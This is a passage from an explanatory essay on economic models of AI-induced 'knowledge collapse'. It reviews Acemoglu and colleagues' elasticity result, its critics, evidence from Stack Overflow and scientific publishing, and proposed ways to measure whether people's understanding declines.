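- τ, the accuracy of the AI system's advice about a person's own case.

Each generation inherits a stock *X*, decides how hard to work, and leaves a new stock to the next:

1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + λ*E*) + Σ²

If Σ² is 1 and people's effort adds ½ to the stock of knowledge, *X*, in each generation, a stock of ½ stays the same. Its 1/*X* is 2, and the next generation's is 1/(½ + ½) + 1, which is also 2. If people stop learning, the stock falls to ⅓, then ¼, then ⅕ over three generations. In the model, a guess about the general state is good enough if it is within one unit of the truth, and the chance of that falls from 52% to 35% over the same period.

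AI would probably reduce people's effort without ending it. If their contribution fell from ½ to ⅙ and stayed there, the stock would settle at ⅓. But the model assumes that knowing the details of a case is useless without general knowledge, as a list of symptoms is to someone who knows no medicine. As *X* falls, people benefit less from effort, so they put in less, and *X* falls further.

Whether this continues until nothing is left depends on how strongly people respond to a lower reward. When *X* is already small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter, and cuts the reward for effort by about 29%. If effort falls by about 4% for each 1% fall in the reward, which economists call an elasticity of 4, people will make a quarter as much effort, just enough to keep *X* at its new level. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth as much, and *X* shrinks towards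 zero. With an elasticity of 2, they make half as much, and *X* recovers.

A community can get stuck with no general knowledge only if the elasticity is above 4. Even then, a community that starts with plenty can keep it if the AI system is not too accurate. Greater accuracy raises the stock of knowledge needed to avoid collapse, and above a certain accuracy the stock disappears however large it was at first. With a lower elasticity there is no tipping point, but a more accurate system still reduces the stock. In both cases, people's welfare generally rises with the system's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

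Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate, if necessary after a temporary ban while people rebuild their knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no company has a reason to make its product worse, and that governments would struggle to agree on such a limit and enforce it. They prefer the other remedy, giving people better ways to pool what they learn, which raises welfare in every version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

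### What the model leaves out

In the basic version, AI gives advice about particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge, but an oracle would add a great deal. Kallel and El Louadi make a similar point about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has already given biologists many shared results. Acemoglu and colleagues include a version in which AI produces some general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, and the more AI adds to it, the more effort people make, because general knowledge makes their own learning more useful. More accurate advice about their own cases still reduces their effort.

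But *X* measures how accurate a community's general beliefs are, not how well anyone understands them. A good enough oracle could keep those beliefs accurate even if everyone stopped learning. Fetzer comes closer to describing a loss of understanding in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, where he writes that when AI shares a piece of knowledge without friction, people have less reason to retrace the steps that led to it.

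The model might be more informative about an oracle if *X* stood for the number of people who had retraced those steps. Each generation would have to retrace them, because experts die and students start from nothing. A community's answers could then improve every year while the number of people who could explain them fell. But the elasticity of 4 comes from the mathematics of guessing accurately, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for understanding.

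Other assumptions make collapse more likely. People in the model learn only because it helps with their own cases. Real doctors also have licences and reputations to protect, as Kallel and El Louadi point out, and some people are curious. If understanding is worth having for its own sake, an oracle doesn't remove that reason to learn. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. The model therefore leaves out grandparents who teach children, and Robbins thinks including them would change the results about stability.

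Nobody has yet measured the elasticity that the main result depends on. The best evidence that people now share less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Some of the reasoning that people would have posted there may have moved into private chats and company documents. A programmer who asks an AI system why her code fails could understand the answer as well as if she had asked in public, but other programmers with the same problem can't read it.

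Other models raise the same concern. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a 2026 model in which people choose between making an effort and using a generative AI system that benefits them less the more they use it. They can end up worse off than before they had it. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community whose members keep making discoveries but increasingly make the same ones. They choose between traditional methods and cheaper AI-assisted ones, whose results cluster around the most typical findings. Public beliefs depend on recent findings, so they stop reflecting unusual ones. In this model, a 20% discount on AI-generated content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

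According to The Decoder, Peterson gives the example of an AI model that answers "monetary policy" when someone asks what causes inflation, which is true but leaves out other causes. An oracle could list them all, so Peterson's result is mainly a warning about systems that give typical answers. But if everyone asks the same few systems, everyone may learn about the same cause first. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that easily accessible knowledge affects which issues people think are important, which gives power to whoever controls the systems.

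### Science that produces more and understands less

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, also worry about narrowing, in their case among scientists. They looked at researchers' hopes that AI will digest the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and review papers. They warn that science could enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less".

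Messeri and Crockett argue that people who depend on experts often mistake the experts' understanding for their own. In an experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well claimed to understand it better themselves, though nobody had explained it to them. Scientists who trust an AI system could make the same mistake. In a group like Hardwig's, each member could also wrongly assume that somebody else understood the system's results.

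AI also makes some questions much easier to study than others, particularly those that researchers can express in numbers. If most scientists choose the easy questions, research becomes like a farm that grows a single crop, efficient but vulnerable to pests. Scientists may also think they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only the ones that suit AI tools.

Messeri and Crockett don't oppose using AI in science, and they see less risk when researchers use it for work they could have done themselves. They also argue that more capable AI won't remove the problem, because people will trust it more. This seems only partly right for an oracle. Relying on one source is risky in the way that planting a single crop is, because one mistake can spread everywhere like a disease, but an oracle would make few mistakes. However, it would answer only the questions people asked,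 and scientists who no longer understood their field might ask dull ones.

Later evidence supports the claim about narrowing, with some reservations. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than equally large samples of other papers, and AI papers led to 22% less engagement between scientists. The AI papers were concentrated in areas where data was plentiful.

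Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so these figures can't show that science as a whole has narrowed by anything like 4.63%. Papers that share any method may have more similar topics than papers that don't. Most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, which researchers can't start using without a lot of data. The study also measured topics and citations, which are poor measures of understanding. Ten scientists who all study the same protein may understand it much better than scientists who each study a different protein understand theirs.

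The number of AI systems people rely on may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models a single AI system that combines everyone's beliefs and compares it with several specialized ones that learn from local or topic-specific data. In this model, replacing the specialized systems with the single one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate about at least one thing. The systems in the model collect beliefs from people and feed them back, so the result matters less if an oracle can check the facts itself.

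### What a population could gain

An AI oracle can free up time for learning, even though it also gives people a reason to stop learning. A biologist who doesn't have to spend four years working out the shape of one protein can spend them studying what the protein does. Kallel and El Louadi mention workplace studies in which AI helped customer-service staff solve problems faster, especially the less experienced ones, and helped professionals write faster and better. These studies show that AI saves time, but not that people use that time to understand anything. AI could also help people share what they learn, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. In the model, this raises λ, so the same effort adds more to general knowledge.

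Teaching could matter more, because an oracle could explain the same step in twenty different ways, at any hour and for almost nothing. Hardwig doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity, and perhaps he was right. But many people decide they are bad at mathematics after a few months with one impatient teacher, and others never have a teacher at all.

Suppose that, without an AI oracle, 100 of every 1,000 people would find a teacher for some subject, and 40 of those would come to understand it. An oracle could teach all 1,000. The number who understand the subject would rise if 60 of them kept asking for explanations until they understood, but it would fall if only 20 did so because the rest were content with answers.

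Who those people are matters too. The original 40 might have included several who went on to become specialists, while the 60 might all stop at the basics. More people would then understand something, which is a gain if understanding is good for each person who has it, but the community could lose the few who understood the subject deeply.

In a lecture at the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus said that people who hand more and more of their judgement to AI could end up with "autocomplete for life". He thinks the best alternative is a shared inquiry, in which another person's questions may change your view but it is still yours. An oracle could take part in such an inquiry with everybody at once, which no human teacher can do.

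### Evidence that would decide between them

Kallel and El Louadi list findings that would count against a collapse:

- people in fields with a lot of AI share as much as before, once researchers allow for reasoning that has moved elsewhere;
- people regularly use the effort they save on harder problems and share the results;
- AI adds at least as much general knowledge as people stop adding;
- AI advice doesn't get worse over a long period.

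The last two would reveal little about understanding, since an oracle could satisfy both even if no human understood anything. The others are more useful, because people who work on harder problems and explain their results in public probably understand some of what they write.

To measure the effect, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing firms or regions that adopt capable AI at different times. Researchers would need to count the people who stop contributing altogether as well as measure the average contribution, because a field that loses half its contributors is in more danger than one where everyone writes a little less. Kallel and El Louadi also warn that such studies measure how people respond at first, while a collapse would depend on how people respond after habits and institutions have changed.

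These comparisons would still need a direct test of understanding. Every few years, researchers could ask random samples of the public to solve and explain unfamiliar problems without AI, and compare places that adopted it early with places that adopted it late. They could also count how many living people can explain why each of a few hundred important results is true and answer questions about it. The public test would show whether patient explanation was reaching people who never had a teacher, and the count would show which subjects had only a few experts left. Researchers would have to begin soon, because the comparison needs places where AI use is still rare.
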